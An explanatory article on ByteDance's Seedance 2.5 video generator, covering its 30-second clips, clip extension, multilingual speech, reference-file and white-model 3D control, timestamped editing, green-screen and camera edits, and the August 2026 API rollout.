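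Several details must stay consistent throughout the shot. The singer's hair and clothes, first seen from behind, must match when she turns round, and her face must stay recognisable in warm, dim and coloured light. Once she has the microphone, it must stay in her hand, and the song must continue as the surroundings change. In a conventional film, an editor could cut between the corridor and the stage, and viewers would forgive a slight difference in lighting, but a continuous take has no such cut. With a 15-second limit, the creator would probably have had to join two clips somewhere in the corridor.

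In a single pass, Seedance 2.5 can generate 30 seconds of video as either one unbroken take or several connected shots. ByteDance says the shots can form a story with a setup, development, turning points and a resolution, and claims smoother transitions between them. Several shots may be more useful than one long take for an advertisement or a dialogue scene.

Another of ByteDance's examples, a Peking Opera scene, shows how hard a continuous take can be. The camera circles an actor playing a warlord, and the flags on his back sweep past the lens as he turns. The camera then moves to his consort, whose long sleeves trace an arc as she dances. Film crews often hide a cut when something blocks the view like this. In a continuous take, the model has to generate those frames too and keep the stage in the right place when the view clears.

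ByteDance selected these clips and did not say how many attempts each one took. The same is true of "The Missing Pair", its short film made entirely with the model. In *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*, Kobsik (2026) presents the film as a demonstration of what the model can do for advertising. Kobsik also compares the 30-second limit with about 10 seconds for Google's Gemini Omni Flash.

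A more independent test appeared two days after the launch, in 钛媒体's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？*. The testers asked for a 30-second farewell at a railway station, in which a character had to show reluctance and restraint mostly through small facial movements. The character's appearance, the lighting and the mood stayed consistent for the full clip. A second prompt described a sword fight in Northern Song China between a man in red and a man in black. The men's faces, clothes and weapons stayed the same from shot to shot, and the movement was fluid. The testers got a usable clip in one or two attempts for most of their scenes.

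These results suggest that ByteDance extended the video length without an obvious loss of stability, at least in scenes with one or two people. However, six tasks are too few to estimate how often the model fails. Generating the video in a single pass removes the joins between clips, but a face can still change partway through, so rgb.ir goes too far in claiming that a single 30-second clip carries no chance of a face or light shifting.

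Users can request a video of any whole number of seconds from 4 to 30, or let the model set the length. Cloudflare's version defaults to 5 seconds.

In 钛媒体's test, Jimeng's automatic content check rejected the first prompts for the farewell and the sword fight, although the testers saw nothing clearly sensitive in the farewell. It accepted both after the testers cut or reworded some phrases. Longer, more detailed prompts took more time and were more likely to fail the check. This affects long clips most, because a story with several events needs a detailed prompt.

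### Extending a clip in rounds

For anything longer than 30 seconds, the user supplies a finished clip and asks the model to continue it. ByteDance's example starts from a video of a man and a little boy on an underground train. The prompt specifies another 30 seconds with the same characters, setting, visual style and sound effects. The boy runs along the carriage with a football, dashes out when the doors open, and leads the man across the platform and into the street. When the man catches him, the boy looks up unhappily, and the man's anger fades. He smiles helplessly and pats the boy on the head.

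Extending a clip differs from generating 60 seconds in one pass because the first clip is already finished, so only the new footage can adapt. In a single pass, the model works on the beginning and the end together, so it can place the boy near the doors early on because he will need to run through them later. In an extension, if the first clip ends in an awkward position, the second has to start there. Errors can also carry over, since a slightly altered face in one round becomes part of the reference for the next.

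Working in rounds has a practical advantage, though. The user can check each part before continuing and repeat only the round that failed.

ByteDance's descriptions of the maximum length don't quite agree. In its launch post, ByteDance promises videos lasting several minutes, while its project page mentions an option to extend twice. Two 30-second extensions would bring a 30-second clip to 90 seconds. A creator might make a longer video by starting again from the last part, but ByteDance doesn't explain how it arrives at several minutes.

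钛媒体's testers asked the model to extend their sword-fight clip by 10 seconds. The clip ended with the two men standing back to back, a few steps apart. The extension held this pose for too long and then began a new fight without build-up, so it looked like a separate scene added to the end. The faces, clothes, weapons and visual style stayed mostly the same.

The extended sword fight was poorly paced, but it had none of the colour shifts or missing and duplicated characters that ByteDance had found in version 2.0's continuations. Visual continuity may have improved, but this is one example, and ByteDance published no extension scores for 2.5 in its launch post.

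### Speech in more than ten languages

Like versions 1.5 pro and 2.0, Seedance 2.5 generates sound and picture together. 张's launch-day article on the financial news site 华尔街见闻, *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次生成翻倍至30秒，AIGC落地加速*, reported native support for more than ten languages. AdGreetz, an outside service that offers the model, puts the number at 11, including English, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean. For version 1.5 pro, ByteDance had listed six languages, which did not include Portuguese, and several Chinese dialects.

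AdGreetz advertises precise lip sync, and 钛媒体 lists matching mouth movements and speaking speed among the new features. The same sentence can take longer in Spanish than in Chinese, so an advertisement made in both languages needs different mouth movements and often a different scene pace. A model that generates speech and picture together can adjust both, whereas dubbing a finished clip leaves the original mouth movements unchanged.

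Support for a language is weak evidence of quality, and ByteDance's launch post contains no scores for pronunciation or lip sync in any language. ByteDance admitted that lips in Seedance 2.0 did not always match the speech when several people talked. The company now says that version 2.5 can preserve the voices of several characters and keep sound and picture together across cuts, but it supports this only with selected examples.

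### Skin, subtitles and unwanted music

Users had complained that people in Seedance 2.0's videos had waxy, oily skin, exaggerated expressions and faces that looked too much alike. ByteDance says it improved textures, skin, eyes, lighting and colour saturation to make Seedance 2.5's clips look less artificial, but it does not explain how.

In 钛媒体's test of the station farewell scene, light fell naturally across the character's face, pores and skin texture looked closer to those of a real person, and the wide eyes and heavy frowns typical of version 2.0 were gone. The improvement was less convincing in an industrial clip of a robot arm picking up an object, which looked more like a product advertisement than factory footage and opened with an unrequested close-up of a pen.

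ByteDance also reduced the number of clips with subtitles or background music that the user didn't request. Video generators probably add them because their training data includes so much online video that has both. ByteDance had tried to limit the problem in Seedance 1.0 by cropping subtitles out of its training clips.

Unwanted subtitles and music make clips harder to edit. An editor who removes subtitles has to fill in the picture behind them, and music is hard to separate cleanly from dialogue in the same soundtrack. If each clip in a scene has different music, the scene will sound disjointed even if the pictures match. ByteDance says it has minimised these problems but has not published how often they occurred before or after the change.

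### What ByteDance has not disclosed

Unlike the three earlier versions, Seedance 2.5 seems to have had no technical paper by early December 2026, more than four months after its launch. Neither ByteDance's launch post nor its project page links to one. The paper on version 2.0 also lagged behind that model's launch, but by only two months.

ByteDance said in its launch post that version 2.5 builds on the architecture of 2.0, but it never described that architecture in detail. The Next Web reported in June that the new model processes sound in the same latent space as the picture. If so, it would differ from Seedance 1.5 pro, which had separate branches for the two. The launch post does not discuss this.

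ByteDance has not disclosed the model's parameter count, training data, training compute or training methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the longer clips came from a larger network, better data, a more efficient form of attention or a combination of these. It doesn't publish generation times either, according to rgb.ir, although it did for version 1.0.

ByteDance is more open about two remaining weaknesses. Complex movements can still look physically implausible, and scenes with several interacting subjects can become unstable. The Chinese statement quoted by 张 limits the second problem to scenes with a very large number of subjects. The English launch post refers to "multiple subjects", which would also cover an ordinary fight or football match.

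## Reference inputs and white-model control

Users of Seedance 2.5 can supply reference files to specify details that a written prompt can leave open, such as what a pianist's face looks like or how high and fast the camera circles the stage. They explain in the prompt what each file is for. One kind of reference, the white model, is a plain 3D mock-up that sets where everything stands and how the camera moves.

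### Limits on files

ByteDance splits the 50-file limit by type, so a user without videos can't add more images instead. The file sizes below come from 钛媒体, and the formats and minimum lengths come from a reseller's page, EmpirioLabs' *Seedance 2.5 API*.

| | Images | Videos | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files per request | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Largest file | 30 MB | 200 MB | 15 MB |
| Length of each file | – | 2 to 30 seconds | 2 to 30 seconds |
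| Total length | – | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Formats | JPEG, PNG, HEIC and others | MP4, MOV | WAV, MP3 |

Reference videos can total only 30 seconds, so ten of them can average just three seconds each. *How To Use Seedance 2.5* (2026), a prompt guide written by ByteDance's cloud business BytePlus and published by fal, recommends 5 to 10 seconds for a video that shows a subject. The limit leaves room for three to six videos of that length. A white-model video presumably counts toward the same total, so a 30-second one would leave no room for other reference videos.

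BytePlus also recommends using only one to eight people or objects across all the images and one to five across the videos, far fewer than the file limits suggest. Users can try up to 12 in images, but results may become less stable. Most of the 30 image slots are therefore more useful for extra views, props and settings than for additional characters. With more than five subjects, separate images of each view usually work better than a collage, but users then have to explain in the prompt which images show the same subject. In one example, four images show a folding desk lamp from four sides, and the prompt specifies that the video must contain only one lamp.

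Cloudflare limits prompts to 2,000 characters, so a user who supplies the maximum of 50 files has an average of at most 40 characters to explain each one.

ByteDance's systems screen images for faces and deepfakes and block some before they reach the model. Dreamina (2026) also prohibits the unauthorised use of a person's likeness. Cloudflare offers a way to use AI-generated characters that the screening would otherwise block, through ByteDance's library of virtual avatars.

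### Assigning a role to each file

The prompt refers to files by tags such as "@Image 5" or "@Video 1". BytePlus advises users to state what each file contributes rather than rely on labels inside the images or on the model to infer it.

A good instruction also specifies what to ignore. One of BytePlus's examples is a scene in a pottery studio with two images and a video:

- Image 1 supplies the potter's face, hairstyle and green apron, but not the background.
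- Image 2 supplies the workbench, the window and the morning light, but not the people in the picture.
- Video 1 supplies the rhythm of the hands as they shape the clay and lift the cup, but not the person, the clothes or the room.

Without these exclusions, a stranger from the photograph of the studio might turn up in the finished clip.

For larger sets of files, BytePlus recommends a procedure with four steps, which it illustrates with four museum workers:

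1. Give each person and object a name and link it to its own image. "@Images 1 through 4 define four characters respectively" is too vague, because it doesn't establish who is in which image.
2. Group the files into characters, props, scenes, motion and audio, and assign each prop to one person. The sample case belongs to the conservator and the record board to the registrar.
3. Write a profile for anyone who appears in several scenes, listing their clothes, props, locations and movements.
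4. For each scene, name only the files it needs and describe how it ends. After the first scene, for instance, the sample case stays beside the conservator's right hand.

The guide suggests that 凤凰网 is optimistic in saying that creators can supply portraits, concept art, prop details and sample videos all at once and the model will interpret them correctly. When 钛媒体's testers supplied 30 images for a drinks advertisement and assigned roles mostly by file type, the clip showed a lemon harvest but ended with orange juice.

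### The concert example

ByteDance Seed's classical concert uses 18 images and a prompt of about 1,300 characters in English. The prompt begins with the format and mood, a 30-second widescreen sequence in warm golden light. It then assigns the images:

| Images | Role |
|---|---|
| 1 | Concert hall |
| 2 | Pianist |
| 3 | Cello |
| 4 | Violin |
| 5 | Lead vocalist |
| 6 to 10 | Rest of the orchestra |
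| 11 to 14 | Choir |
| 15 to 18 | Audience seating |

The prompt tells the model to "strictly follow" only the vocalist's image. The vocalist is at the centre of the scene, so viewers would notice a change in that face first. The prompt assigns images to the choir and the rest of the orchestra in ranges, the kind of wording BytePlus warns against for named characters. Ranges do less harm here because it hardly matters which singer stands where in a choir.

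The images show what people and places look like, and the text gives the performers' positions. The pianist is at the piano, the orchestra sits on both sides and toward the rear, and the choir stands at the back. The prompt then lists the events in order. The camera starts high above the hall, the pianist strikes the keys, and the vocalist steps into the spotlight and sings. The camera moves across the violin, the cello and the orchestra before the choir joins in. The vocalist makes eye contact with people in the front row, who smile and nod, and the camera pulls back for the applause.

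ByteDance specified the music in much less detail. It supplied no audio file and didn't name a piece. It asked only for a bright violin and a warm cello, so the model had to invent the melody and whatever the vocalist sings. A user who wanted a particular song could add a recording as an audio reference.

### Motion, style and voice

A reference video can supply a movement, camera path or pace without supplying the person who appears in it. If the video already shows the movement clearly, the prompt should name the qualities to copy and not describe the movement again, because the description might contradict the video. For example, the prompt might say that a dancer turns right when the video shows the dancer turning left.

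To illustrate style references, BytePlus describes a travel video made from six photographs of friends at a night market. A reference video supplies only the editing rhythm, the transitions and the hand-drawn stickers at the edges of the frame. The prompt calls for only slow camera moves and small gestures, such as blinking or raising a glass, with the stalls, table and bridge railing kept stable. A single image can also define the colours, materials and mood of a whole clip.

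Audio references can supply a character's voice, specific dialogue, background noise or music. In the prompt, users put new dialogue in curly brackets, music in round brackets, sound effects in angle brackets and subtitles in heavy square brackets. BytePlus recommends naming the language before any line that isn't in Chinese. If the model speaks an English line in Chinese, BytePlus suggests stronger wording that includes accent and delivery, such as "authentic Los Angeles English".

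Seedance 2.0 was weak at combining a picture of a person with a recording of a voice, and ByteDance's launch post for version 2.5 includes no new score for that task.

Seedance 2.5 can also work from sound alone. In Cloudflare's API, the text prompt is optional if the user supplies at least one reference, which can be an audio clip. If someone uploaded only a 20-second monologue, the model would have to invent the speaker, the room and the camera work, so the user would have very little control over the picture.

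### First frames, last frames and storyboards

A first or last frame fixes the whole composition at one moment, whereas most references supply qualities that the model can use anywhere in a clip. The user supplies a first frame and, optionally, a last frame, and the model generates the movement between them. Cloudflare's API has a separate field for each and accepts a last frame only with a first frame.

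Users can also set these frames in the prompt by stating that Image 1 is the first frame and Image 2 the last, which allows them to add other references. In BytePlus's example, two images show a perfumer's table before and after she mixes a fragrance. A third defines her face and apron, and a fourth defines the glass bottle. The prompt must state that the third and fourth images should not change the composition of the first two. Scenario's *Seedance 2.5* (2026), a help page from an outside platform, explains that the model infers the type of task from the files and the prompt, so users don't have to select a mode.

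The video takes its aspect ratio from the first image. If the last image has a different shape, the model may stretch it. Users can still choose the length of the clip.

For more control over the middle of a video, users can supply keyframes, a series of pictures showing successive moments. In BytePlus's example, four keyframes show an orange paper aeroplane lying on a classroom desk, being lifted by a hand, flying past a window and coming to rest on a bookcase. Keyframes set the order of events and the main positions, but the model won't reproduce every picture exactly.

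A storyboard gives looser control. It combines sketches of several shots, preferably no more than 15, in a single image, and the user explains the reading order and describes each shot in the prompt. The sketches should be simple line drawings with little text, and the user should tell the model not to copy the drawing style.

A white model can specify details that even good keyframes leave out, such as the path a subject takes and how fast the camera follows. Two keyframes can show a museum guide at opposite ends of a gallery, but not whether she walks along the wall or straight across the room.

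### From a rough 3D scene to a finished clip

ByteDance's English launch post calls a white model a "clay render", and the BytePlus guide calls it a "blockout". 凤凰网 compares its look to grey plasticine. The guide's museum example shows how a user gets from simple shapes to a finished video:

1. The user builds a rough scene in 3D software. A tall cylinder stands for the museum guide and a rectangular block for a display cart.
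2. The user animates the shapes and the camera. The cylinder pushes the block along a wall while the camera stays still, except for one move toward the subject, and there are two cuts.
3. The software exports the animation as a plain grey video, which the user uploads as a reference.
4. The user adds images for the look. One shows the guide's face, blue uniform and name badge, another the cart's white metal frame and clear cover, and a third the gallery with its curved walls and strip lights.
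5. The prompt links the cylinder to the guide and the block to the cart. It tells the model to keep the paths, the camera movement and the cuts, but to discard the grey shapes and the empty background.
6. Seedance generates the finished clip.

The user can correct the staging in the 3D scene before paying for a generation. If the camera reaches the cart too late, changing the camera's speed in the scene is more reliable than rewriting the prompt.

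BytePlus distinguishes between coarse and fine white models. The museum scene uses a coarse one, in which a cylinder shows a person's position but nothing about her body. Simple shapes are usually enough to show position. Arms or wings are worth adding only if the user animates them fully, because otherwise the finished movement may look stiff or Seedance may misread the shapes.

A fine white model already has the complete form of the final subject and needs only a new surface. In BytePlus's example, a moving sculpture with three rings, Seedance keeps the structure, rotation and circling camera, and turns the grey surfaces into brushed brass and blue glass. The user should remove path lines, axes and other editing marks before exporting a fine model, presumably because Seedance could treat them as parts of the object.

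### What the white model fixes

A white model can set the layout of a scene, the characters' poses and paths, the order in which they enter, the camera's position and movement, the shot sizes and the timing of cuts. It can also show where the light comes from and when it changes. Materials, faces, clothes and weather come from other references or the text. Seedance 2.5 fills in whatever these inputs don't specify.

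In 钛媒体's test, the white model contained only blocks for buildings and outlines of roads. Seedance kept the buildings in place and added the grey, ruined surfaces the testers requested.

According to ByteDance, Seedance uses the spatial information in a white model to generate the direction, colour, strength and shadows of the light. For example, the grey shapes can show that a column stands between a lamp and a wall. Conventional 3D software calculates how light travels through the scene, but a video generator predicts what the picture should look like, so a shadow can look convincing and still fall in the wrong place.

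ByteDance's car-assembly example takes structure and appearance from separate inputs. The white model supplies the camera work, the composition, the shape and position of the parts, the order of assembly and the path of each part. A single image supplies the materials, lighting, colours, reflections and atmosphere. The prompt doesn't list any parts. The animation shows how dozens of components move into place, in the right order and without passing through one another, which would take far more than 2,000 characters to describe.

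However, the image can't show every surface of every part, so the model still has to invent some surfaces. For product specifications that must be completely accurate, BytePlus recommends combining prepared reference material and generated video with post-production. The car example is therefore good evidence that Seedance can make an attractive product film, but weaker evidence that it can produce reliable assembly instructions.

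Another of ByteDance's examples uses the same method for a children's story. The white model sets the pace, the camera movement and the character's path through nine stages, including a flight with mythical beasts, a dive among manta rays and a return to the bedroom, where a father tucks in the blanket. An image supplies the character design and the fairy-tale look. Because the maximum length is 30 seconds, each stage averages at most a little over three seconds.

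### Depth maps, poses and earlier workarounds

Researchers had guided image generators with spatial information for years before Seedance 2.5. ControlNet, a method from 2023, adds a trainable branch to an existing image generator. The branch can take a depth map, which records how far each point in a picture is from the camera, or a stick figure that shows the position of a person's joints. The user describes everything else in words.

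A white-model video carries much of the same information as depth maps and poses, along with the camera movement and cuts. ControlNet uses a separately trained branch for each kind of guidance, whereas a Seedance user can state in the prompt which properties of the video to keep. ByteDance hasn't disclosed whether Seedance converts white models into depth maps or poses internally.

Some creators were working this way before ByteDance advertised it. 石臻说AI's *做 AI 视频，先让 Blender 把镜头演一遍* (2026), published nine days before the launch of 2.5, describes staging a scene in the 3D program Blender first, with an AI operating the software. This took more work but gave more control than using only prompts and reference images, which had let the characters' positions and the camera's route drift between shots.

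### Plugins for Maya and Blender

In China, Jimeng launched plugins for Blender and the professional animation program Maya alongside the model, according to 中金在线's *华策、柠萌、完美世界影视率先体验Seedance 2.5，携手即梦探索AI影像创作新可能* (2026). Outside China, Dreamina's *Turn GPT-6 Astra Blender Scenes into Videos with Seedance 2.5* describes Clay Renderer, a Blender plugin. After the user renders the scene in Blender and clicks a button, the plugin loads the video into Dreamina's website as a reference. The user still has to choose the settings, write the prompt and check the result.

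The plugin saves the user from exporting, finding and uploading a file, but Seedance still receives only a video. If the camera never shows the back of an object, the model gets no information about it. Dreamina's page documents no direct import of common 3D formats, such as OBJ or Blender's own format. Changes in the generated clip don't update the Blender scene.

According to the same page, a scene doesn't need finished animation or rigging (the internal joints that allow a 3D character to move). Seedance can invent the movement, but a white model without animated characters doesn't set their paths or timing, so the user gives up much of the control that the method offers. Dreamina also suggests having OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra build the Blender scene, but says it didn't test this combination for the page.

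For Maya, Dreamina's *Maya 3D Model to AI Video* describes exporting and uploading a reference and doesn't mention a plugin. Dreamina promises there to "keep your timing exact, not approximate", but the page's FAQ says the model may not reproduce every frame accurately. The second statement is more credible because it matches BytePlus's guidance. User praise on the two pages is little help in judging the tools because it is all dated between January and mid-July, before Seedance 2.5 was released.

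Xiaoyunque (小云雀), another ByteDance creation app, offers white-model rendering as well. 爱范儿's *马斯克要用AI打造《奥德赛》电影，我用小云雀Seedance 2.5提前实现了* (2026) also lists a "3D director's desk" and a character library among the app's exclusive features.

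## Editing by timestamp, green screen and camera angle

Seedance 2.5 can also edit existing video. The user uploads a clip and describes in the prompt what to change and what to keep. According to 张, users can alter the characters, action, sound or plot in a chosen part of the clip. Seedance 2.0 and several rivals could already edit footage in the spring, so 凤凰网 exaggerates the contrast when it says older tools had to regenerate a whole clip to turn a red bottle on a table blue.

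### Planning a new clip by the second

Users can put timestamps in a prompt for a new clip to set when things should happen, or in an edit to limit a change to a few seconds of finished footage.

ByteDance Seed's Peking Opera prompt uses timestamps to plan the video, with the first 5 seconds for the warlord, seconds 6 to 10 for his consort, and seconds 11 to 20 for a fight with a second warrior.

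BytePlus, in its guide on fal, describes three ways to write a time:

- A range covers a stage of the action. From 0 to 5 seconds, a hand places a white plate on an empty table. From 5 to 10 seconds, a glass replaces the plate, and from 10 to 15 a green vase replaces the glass.
- An exact point marks a single event, such as a fast camera turn to the left at 5 seconds.
- A delay links two events. Three seconds after a character presses a button, the lights begin to go out.

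In the table example, the prompt also describes how each stage ends, for instance with only the glass left in the centre. This gives the model a starting point for the next stage.

BytePlus calls a time range a time budget, and an action may start slightly before or after the boundary. The model has more freedom to fill the time if a range contains too little action, while too much may make the clip cut too often or skip events. For ordinary stories, BytePlus recommends describing the stages in order without times, and using one-second timing only for moments that need it, such as an entrance or a musical beat.

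钛媒体 reports that timestamps are accurate to within one second. Neither ByteDance nor 钛媒体's testers published measured timing errors, so the figure is closer to a specification than a test result. At 24 frames a second, a one-second error is 24 frames, while film editors place cuts on an exact frame. Even a half-second error is obvious when a cut is meant to land on the beat of a song, though it rarely spoils a story if a character enters that late.

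The harder part of precise timing is probably learning what "at 5 seconds" means, since few training videos have descriptions that give exact times. Compression probably doesn't limit the precision. In Seedance 1.0, one step of the latent grid covered four frames, or a sixth of a second. If version 2.5 is similar, its network can represent events much more finely than one second.

### Changing a few seconds of a finished clip

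In BytePlus's example of a timed edit, the user wants to change the cool blue light on a room's right-hand wall to warm orange from second 4 to second 7 only. The prompt names the uploaded video as the sole master, limits the change to the wall and the area it lights, and lists what must stay the same: the character's face, clothes, position and movement, the room, the camera work, the dialogue and the background noise. The prompt does allow the character's skin to respond to the new light; otherwise, the model might leave a blue-lit face beside an orange wall.

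Runware, an outside service that sells the model, gives an example in its guide *Editing video* of adding lightning to a shot of a lighthouse in a storm. Two forks of lightning flash between 0:02 and 0:04, briefly lighting up the cliff and the water before the dim light returns.

Lightning suits this kind of edit because the scene looks the same once it has passed. If the user instead had a man put on a hat between seconds 2 and 4, the hat would vanish when the window ended, because he is bareheaded at second 5 in the original footage. For any change that would last, the user has to extend the window to the end of the clip or include a reason for the change to be undone, such as one for the man to take the hat off.

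Runware recommends starting the prompt with a verb such as "remove", "replace" or "relight", and describing both the old state and the new one. "From a cool overcast afternoon to a warm amber dusk" works better than "make it warmer". Users also need to name what should stay the same, because otherwise the model tends to change more than they asked for.

The edited video keeps the shape and approximate length of the original, and users can't set either. BytePlus warns that the length may differ by up to about 0.3 seconds, or seven frames at 24 frames a second, which can cause problems for an editor who wants to use the original soundtrack with the new picture or cut back to the original halfway through. BytePlus recommends source videos of less than 20 seconds, although the model accepts up to 30.

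### Why the rest of the picture can change

ByteDance hasn't explained how Seedance 2.5 makes edits. In a typical design, the transformer receives the latents of the source video as guidance and generates the whole clip again from noise, whereas conventional editing software changes only the pixels that an editor selects. If the user changes a bottle, such a model also regenerates the table, the wallpaper and the person sitting there. Even a perfect copy of the latents would lose a little detail in decoding.

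A good edit often has to change things the user never mentioned while leaving everything else alone. A new lamp has to light the wall and the hands near it, and a glass that replaces a plate needs a different shadow and a different sound when someone puts it down. Pasting the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited area would preserve the background, but the edit would often look false because the new light and shadows would be missing there. It is hard to determine which parts of the video should change and which should stay the same. An edit limited to a few seconds must also match the original at both ends, so that nothing jumps in position, speed or brightness.

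*Reasoning to Align* (2026), a paper on another editing method, lists the usual failures of video editors: the edit is missing or in the wrong place, it leaks into other parts of the picture, or the picture flickers from frame to frame.

ByteDance measured part of this problem for Seedance 2.0 with an editing consistency score, which rates how well a model preserves the parts outside the edit. *Seedance 2.0* reports a score of 3.75 out of 5 for the model, compared with 3.09 for Kling 3 Omni, 2.78 for Kling O1 and 2.22 for Vidu Q2 Pro. ByteDance calls editing "more reliable" on its project page for version 2.5, but has published neither a new consistency score nor a success rate.

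The August 2026 paper *CoinVE-200K* tested Seedance 2.0 on prompts that combine several edits. In one example, Seedance 2.0 put red beans in a bowl that should have been empty. The paper's own editing model kept the bowl empty and scored higher for making the right change in the right area. The researchers built both that model and the test, so the example is better evidence that Seedance 2.0 can make this kind of error than of how often it does.

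钛媒体's testers used Seedance 2.5 to replace the unrequested pen in their robot-arm clip with a phone, and saw no change in the rest of the video. This is encouraging, but it is one edit judged by eye, and small changes in wall texture or finger position are easy to miss without comparing the two versions frame by frame.

Automatic comparison is difficult too. *VEFX-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing video editors, says that common measures such as SSIM don't directly capture unintended edits. SSIM compares the structure of two images, so its score falls both when the bottle changes as requested and when the wallpaper changes by mistake. To tell these changes apart, a tester has to mark which areas were allowed to change or ask people to judge the edits.

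BytePlus says that a prompt can't guarantee a frame-by-frame match with the source. Runware claims that one relighting example "kept every pixel of the performance and the camera", which can't be literally true because new light on a woman's face changes the pixels that show it.

### Green-screen editing

In ordinary green-screen work, a crew films a performer against a plain green backdrop, and software then replaces the green with another picture. This preserves the performance very well, but the performer is still lit by studio lamps and their coat hangs in still air. Artists therefore usually have to correct the colours and add shadows before the two pictures seem to belong together.

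ByteDance Seed says that Seedance 2.5 replaces the background and also generates the performer's response to the new place.

| | Ordinary background replacement | Seedance 2.5, according to ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Move as they did in the studio | Flutter in a direction that suits the new scene |
| Hair | Stays as filmed | Changes with the surroundings |
| Gait | Keeps the rhythm of the studio floor | Adapts its rhythm to the new scene |
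| Light | Comes from the studio lamps until an artist corrects it | Interacts with the new surroundings |

ByteDance's example starts from green-screen footage of a football player with obstacles and training poles. The prompt asks the model to generate the background, the obstacles, the player's clothes and the supporting characters. It divides the 15 seconds into three scenes:

- From 0 to 4 seconds, the player trains outdoors, and the obstacles become rocks, bricks, tyres and wooden crates.
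- From 4 to 10 seconds, the player is in a locker room, where friends offer encouragement.
- From 10 to 15 seconds, the player is in an international match. The training poles become defenders and a goalkeeper, and the player scores.

The props make the task easier because the footage already shows where the obstacles stand and how the player moves relative to them, so the model can put a crate or a defender in the same place. A conventional green-screen artist would have to remove each pole and then film or animate a person to replace it.

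Defenders are harder than crates, however, because a pole doesn't move and viewers expect a defender to turn, run and reach for the ball. If a generated defender lunges and the player doesn't react, because nobody lunged in the studio, the scene looks wrong. The last five seconds of this prompt therefore depend on interaction between subjects, which ByteDance admits is a weakness.

ByteDance also promises to keep the main subject intact while adapting the subject's gait, but these aims can conflict. If the player ran across a flat studio floor and the new scene is a muddy field, a convincing run would be heavier than the one filmed. A director who cares about the exact performance may still prefer the original run.

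The user can specify in the prompt how much of the subject changes with the background. In BytePlus's example, a sunlit greenhouse replaces a light grey backdrop behind a person with raised arms. The prompt allows changes only outside the person's silhouette and requires the face, hair, clothes, expression, size and movement to stay the same. This is close to ordinary background replacement. Runware's example moves a presenter from a grey studio to a bright office. It keeps her gestures and lip movements but asks for new light along her edges, so that she doesn't look pasted into the room.

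Neither example needs a green backdrop, because the model can separate a person from any plain wall. Runware notes that a clean, evenly lit backdrop still gives a cleaner separation.

张 and 凤凰网 repeat ByteDance's claim that the model follows the physical rules of the new scene. As with shadows from white models, Seedance predicts what cloth in the wind should look like without calculating the wind. ByteDance shows one finished football clip and doesn't say how many attempts it took or how closely the player's movements match the footage.

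### Moving the camera after filming

Camera editing keeps the events of a video and changes the viewpoint. ByteDance Seed's example is a 15-second video of two people making breakfast. The prompt is to change only the camera movement and keep the characters, actions and visual style the same.

For the first 4 seconds, the camera flies close past the pan like a tiny drone, follows the toast as it pops up and swings round to the coffee. From 4 to 7 seconds, it moves along the rim of the pan and follows a fried egg as it flips and lands. From 7 to 11 seconds, the camera rises until it looks straight down, then descends across the plate and some keys. In the last 4 seconds, it follows the hands in close-up, moves in on the breakfast and pulls back to show both people.

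The timestamps here have to match events already in the video. The egg flips between seconds 4 and 7 in the source, so moving the camera to the egg at second 2 would show it still lying in the pan.

A video records only the surfaces that faced the camera. A new view from straight above may show the tops of people's heads, the bottom of a cup or the worktop behind the toaster. If the source never showed these, the model has to invent them and keep them the same when the camera returns to them.

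The model also has to invent detail for close-ups. If the egg is 60 pixels wide in the source and 600 in the new shot, each original pixel becomes about 100, and the model must make up the extra detail, such as bubbles and browned edges. It must estimate depth as well, because a single view doesn't determine how far the egg is from the camera or how high it flies.

Invented details do little harm in a breakfast scene, but they matter more if a company wants to show the back of a real product, where the model might invent a socket or a label. The user can reduce the guesswork by supplying pictures of the hidden sides, or by planning the camera path with a white model before generating anything. ByteDance published no comparison of the breakfast video with a real recording from the new angles, which would be the best test of the invented details' accuracy.

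### Removing and replacing objects

The simplest local edit is removing an object. Runware removes a delivery scooter from a shot in which the camera moves slowly past a bakery. The model fills the gap with cobblestones and kerb, and has to invent any part of them that the scooter hid for the whole shot.

The user can replace an object with a specific one by adding a reference image. In BytePlus's example, a white folding lamp replaces a yellow one on a desk. The image defines only the new lamp's appearance, structure and material, and everything else comes from the source video. The white lamp must enter and leave when the yellow one did, turn its arm at the same speed, and stay behind any hand that passed in front of the old lamp. The prompt also specifies exactly one white lamp, to stop the model from adding a second.

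The task is harder when the two objects have different shapes. If the new lamp has a shorter arm, the hand in the original footage would grasp empty air, so the model has to change either the hand or the lamp. BytePlus recommends one to five reference images for an edit and says results may be less stable with six to eight.

Companies can use the same method to sell several versions of a product. Runware suggests filming one clip and then replacing the product with a version in each colour of the range. Customers could compare the videos side by side, so they would easily see any unwanted change to the rest of the scene.

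### Editing the sound

Unlike version 2.0, version 2.5 can edit a video's sound. Users can change the dialogue, language, voices, music and sound effects separately. In April, *Seedance 2.0* listed audio editing as a task that none of the compared models supported.

One of BytePlus's prompts removes the background music but keeps the dialogue, background noise and sounds of the action. This helps when the model adds unwanted music. Runware describes replacing the music with an uploaded recording, and changing only the dialogue between 0:04 and 0:07. Removing music is difficult in a similar way to editing part of a picture, because the model has to do it without leaving traces of the music under the speech or making the voices sound thinner. Neither company gives test results for this.

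In another prompt, BytePlus asks the model to change a presenter's speech to American English while preserving the meaning, the speaking times and the source video's visuals. Keeping the speaking times may force the presenter to talk faster or slower. Taken literally, the instruction to keep the visuals would leave the presenter's mouth forming the words of the original language, so a user who wants matching lips should say that the mouth may change.

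## August 2026: the API, its price and the outside services that sold it

For a week after the launch, the public could use Seedance 2.5 only in ByteDance's own products. TechNode reported at the time that an API would arrive soon on Volcano Engine's Ark platform. On the morning of 7 August, 凤凰网科技 expected a public test to begin at 2 pm. At 2:14 pm, 第一财经 (Yicai) reported that Volcano Engine had opened the service (*火山引擎上线Seedance 2.5 API服务*, 2026). Other companies could now build the model into their own software and sell access to it.

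### The spread through August

The opening date outside China is less clear. According to Leadde, an outside video service, ByteDance said at launch that access through BytePlus was "coming soon". Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared*, apparently written in early August, describes access through BytePlus as already live. But in late August CometAPI, a reseller, still called broad access unconfirmed, although BytePlus had published a price and a model name. Leadde notes that a product page, a price and an API that every account can use don't always appear together. BytePlus may well have served some partners before it opened the model to everyone.

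| Date | Where customers could use Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Jimeng, Doubao Pro and Coze |
| 7 August | Volcano Engine's API |
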